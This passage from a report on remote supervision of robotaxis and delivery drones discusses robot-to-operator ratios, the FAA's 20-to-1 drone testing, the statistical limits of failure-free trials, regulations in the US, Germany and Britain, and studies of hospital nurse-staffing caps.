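| Traffic after a stadium event | Partly; the schedule doesn't show that a game is running late |
| A gate that is usually open but locked today | Only after a car or a person reports it |
| A police officer's order to stay out of a street | Only after someone enters it, and only until the officer changes it |

Suppose a police officer tells a field worker at 6:10 p.m. that robotaxis must stay off Elm Street until an ambulance leaves. At 6:12, an agent in another state sees a clear road on camera and approves a route down the street. The field worker could have prevented this by marking the street as closed on the map right away, but would have had to guess when it would reopen. If the closure expired at 7 p.m. and the ambulance was still there, the software would route cars into its path. The software should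 therefore prompt someone to check that the ambulance has left before it reopens the street.

Rudin and colleagues propose measuring how long a center takes to put such an avoidance area into effect and how often vehicles enter one. They also stress that remote centers don't replace local teams, who recover vehicles and know the area. When an officer's instructions conflict with the map, the agent needs to be able to reach a local team member while the car is still waiting.

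## How the number of robots per operator is approved

Regulators have mostly let companies decide how many robots each operator may supervise. The FAA limits an ordinary small-drone pilot to one aircraft at a time, but a delivery company can test a much higher ratio and ask the FAA for permission to use it. California, Germany and Great Britain don't set a number for driverless cars.

### Two ways to set a ratio

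Rudin and colleagues describe a bottom-up method and a top-down one. In the bottom-up method, a company measures how often operators are overloaded at a given ratio of robots to operators, then lowers the ratio until overload is rare enough. Suppose operators are overloaded 6% of the time with 12 robots, 3% with ten and 1% with eight. Twelve robots may be fine if the worst result of an overloaded minute is a late delivery, but eight may be too many if it is an injured pedestrian. The measurements don't show which overload rate is acceptable, so the company also needs to analyze what can go wrong during overload.

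Their example is the 100-robot study, where overload had more to do with network failures and unreliable software than with the number of robots. In a center like that, assigning fewer robots to each operator would cost money without fixing the main problem. A researcher quoted in IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* says five vehicles are enough to keep operations efficient without overwhelming the supervisor. That figure is for people who monitor vehicles, so it can't be applied to agents who take requests from a queue.

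In the top-down method, the company proposes a ratio and demonstrates that the whole system works at that ratio in every condition it plans to operate in. It doesn't have to explain how it chose the number. Rudin and colleagues add that a company can use the method on its own, by raising the ratio in steps until failures appear and settling near that point. This avoids measuring workload, but it leaves little margin. A short trial at each step also probably won't reveal a failure that happens once in a thousand shifts.

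### Testing drones at 20 to 1

The FAA uses the top-down method for some commercial drones, in a "durability and reliability" process that FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes as the first of its kind in the world. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for the Hummingbird, a 15-pound delivery drone made by Wing, show how it works:

1. The company describes the operation it wants, including the weather, the population density below, the staff's duties and the control equipment. Wing proposed up to 20 drones per pilot.
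2. The company and the FAA agree on test plans. The amount of testing depends on the reliability level the company has proposed.
3. The company flies the drones across the full range of conditions and at the highest ratio. No flight may end in a crash, a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area or an emergency landing outside the recovery area. The pilots must not need exceptional skill or alertness.
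4. The company demonstrates what happens after probable failures, such as the loss of a motor, satellite navigation or the radio link, again at the highest ratio.
5. If a test fails, the FAA decides how much flying to repeat. It can reset the accumulated hours to zero if the drone needs a major redesign.
6. The certificate covers only operations within the limits that the company has demonstrated.

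The criteria don't specify a number of flight hours, so an outsider can't tell from them how much flying at a 20-to-1 ratio an approval would be based on.

The FAA designed this process for at most 20 aircraft per pilot, and a company that wants more faces extra coordination and delay. Rudin and colleagues therefore aren't quite right that the regulator doesn't define a limit on the ratio. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted the FAA to study whether one pilot can fly several drones, and to do so before writing any criteria. It also asked for special training and a second person who could step in. The FAA replied that the company would have to pass its tests at the highest ratio, but it didn't explain where the figure of 20 came from.

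### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a company runs 300 shifts at its proposed ratio and no operator becomes dangerously overloaded. If the chance of such a failure is p in each shift, and the shifts are independent, the chance of n shifts without one is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, a company would get through 300 shifts without a failure about one time in 20. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

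(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. For a center with 210 shifts a day, such as the one with 70 seats, the bound works out as follows:

| Shifts without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures in the full center could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 21 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 7 weeks |

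The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

Counting flight hours also overstates how long the pilots have been tested. If a company logs 3,000 flight hours with 20 drones in the air per pilot, its pilots have worked only 150 hours. If nothing fails in that time, the company can conclude that drones fail at most about once per 1,000 flight hours, but only that pilots fail at most about once per 50 hours of work. To show that pilots fail at most once per 10,000 hours, it would need 30,000 pilot hours without a failure, or 600,000 flight hours at this ratio.

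The test may never include the hardest moments, such as two drones needing help at once. Suppose each drone needs its pilot's help once every 100 hours, for three minutes. With 20 drones, the pilot gets a problem every five hours and is busy 1% of the time, so a second problem arrives during the first about once every 500 hours. The chance of such an overlap in 150 hours is only 26%. The company can still test an overlap by staging failures, as in the FAA's fourth step, if it stages two at once. Doubling the ratio to 40 drones would make overlaps four times as frequent, so good results at 20 to 1 are weak support for 40 to 1.

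The Small UAV Coalition, an industry group, objected to restarting the count after a single failure. If a company keeps the failure in its record and changes nothing, the upper bound rises from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so it needs 58% more trials to reach the same bound, which is much less than starting again. But if the company redesigns the drone, the earlier hours were flown with a different design, and the FAA has good reason to discount them. Similarly, a software update that changes how often robots request help makes an earlier test of the ratio weaker evidence.

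Three hundred shifts worked by the same five people in good weather also provide less evidence than 300 independent trials. In addition, people who know they are being tested tend to pay closer attention.

### What the rules require

The FAA's rule for small drones, *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), prohibits a person from piloting more than one at a time. The FAA can waive this limit, which lets one pilot legally run a light show with hundreds of drones.

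In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Each flight would have a flight coordinator instead of a pilot. Nilsson (2025) writes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. The proposed limit does not specify a number of aircraft. The FAA would assess, case by case, proposals to fly several drones at once, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

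The proposal would limit a company with a package delivery permit to 100 aircraft, and larger operations would need a certificate and closer oversight. But a fleet limit doesn't control workload, because 100 drones could have 20 coordinators or one. Coordinators wouldn't need a pilot certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that pilot certification doesn't fit aircraft that mostly fly themselves.

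The FAA sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under review on 3 December, with a deadline that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The evidence behind the rule includes more than 48,000 flights beyond the operator's sight in a federal test program (ExecutiveGov, *FAA Expands BEYOND Program to Advance Drone Operations*). Even if none of those flights had failed, the total could not be used to determine how many drones one person can safely supervise without data on how many each person was supervising.

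California regulates response times more closely than ratios. Its 2018 rules for driverless testing required companies to train remote operators and ensure that they held the right class of driver's license. Since July 2026, a 2024 law has required companies to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. The state's motor vehicle department also adopted rules in 2026 that give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency crews. Waymo's hotline took far longer than that during the San Francisco blackout. These limits apply only to messages from officials, so a car's own request for help can wait longer.

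German law requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously but must act without delay when the vehicle signals a problem. A 2022 ordinance set the supervisor's qualifications, which include a driver's license and an engineering degree or comparable technical qualification. These qualifications help a supervisor understand a fault, but a well-qualified supervisor can still be assigned too many vehicles.

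In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators of vehicles that travel without a responsible person on board. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The Act leaves the details to later regulations, and the government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

| Rules | Robots per person | Competence | Response time |
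|---|---|---|---|
| US small drones | One, unless waived | Pilot certificate | None |
| US drones beyond sight (proposed) | As many as the person can manage safely | Company training | None |
| California driverless cars | No number | Training and a driver's license for testing (2018 rules) | 30 seconds for emergency crews' calls; two minutes for orders to clear an area |
| Germany | No number | Technical qualification and a driver's license | "Without delay" |
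| Great Britain | No number in the Act | Operator license, details to follow | None in the Act |

### For and against a fixed cap

An inspector can check a cap by counting robots and the people logged in. A duty to have "adequate" staff takes far more work to enforce, and the company makes the first judgment about what is adequate. A company with 1,000 robots can save a lot of money by going from ten robots per operator to 15. It then fills 67 seats instead of 100 and needs about 240 fewer employees, at the 7.3 employees per seat calculated earlier. A manager who wants to stay at ten has to argue against that saving every year, usually without an accident to cite as evidence. A legal cap makes that argument unnecessary, and it also protects careful companies from competitors who cut staff.

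The same number of robots per operator can produce very different workloads. Suppose two fleets each have 20 robots per operator, and each request takes 150 seconds. If each robot asks for help every three hours, the operator is busy 28% of the time. If each asks every 30 hours, the operator is busy less than 3% of the time and will struggle to stay alert. A cap of 20 robots per operator requires the same staff for both fleets, so the second fleet's better software doesn't reduce the staff it needs.

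A regulator could make the cap a default and let a company exceed it after demonstrating that a higher ratio is safe, much as the FAA does with waivers for small drones. The regulator then wouldn't have to prove that the higher ratio is dangerous. The approval should lapse when the software or the task changes substantially, and it needs conditions an inspector can check, such as a maximum waiting time.

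### Evidence from hospitals

Air traffic control offers little evidence on caps because a sector's MAP is an alert, not a cap. Hospitals offer more. California has limited the number of patients per nurse since 2004. The limit is two in intensive care and five on general medical and surgical wards.

Rudin and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, Michael Rothberg and colleagues (2005) calculated the cost and mortality of ratios from eight patients per nurse down to four. The eight-patient ratio cost the least and had the highest mortality. Each reduction saved lives but cost more, and there was no obvious stopping point. The last reduction, to four patients, cost the most per life saved, about $136,000. A cap on patients or robots therefore depends on how much a society will pay for safety, as well as on how many one person can handle.

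The second study, by Anna Lee and colleagues (2017), measured nurses' workload by scoring the treatment that each intensive care patient needed. Survival was significantly lower when the workload per nurse was above 52 points, and higher when it was below 40. The study is observational, so differences between patients may explain part of this. Still, a limit on the number of patients per nurse doesn't account for how much treatment each patient needs. California's limit of two would allow a nurse to have two patients at 30 points each, a total of 60, but not three patients at 12 points each, a total of 36.

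Neither study tested a legal cap, but Matthew McHugh and colleagues did in 2021, when they compared 27 hospitals in Queensland, Australia, that had to meet new minimum nurse-to-patient ratios with 28 that didn't. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the first group and didn't change significantly in the second. The state had chosen which hospitals to include, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Andrew Cook and colleagues found in 2012 that California's law had reduced the number of patients per nurse, but they saw no matching improvement in the two measures of patient safety they examined.

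These results apply best to operators with assigned robots. A nurse has to notice when a patient who hasn't called for help is getting worse, and each extra patient leaves less time to check. An operator with ten drones has the same difficulty. For agents who serve a queue, the hospital studies support a limit on workload more strongly than a limit on the number of vehicles.
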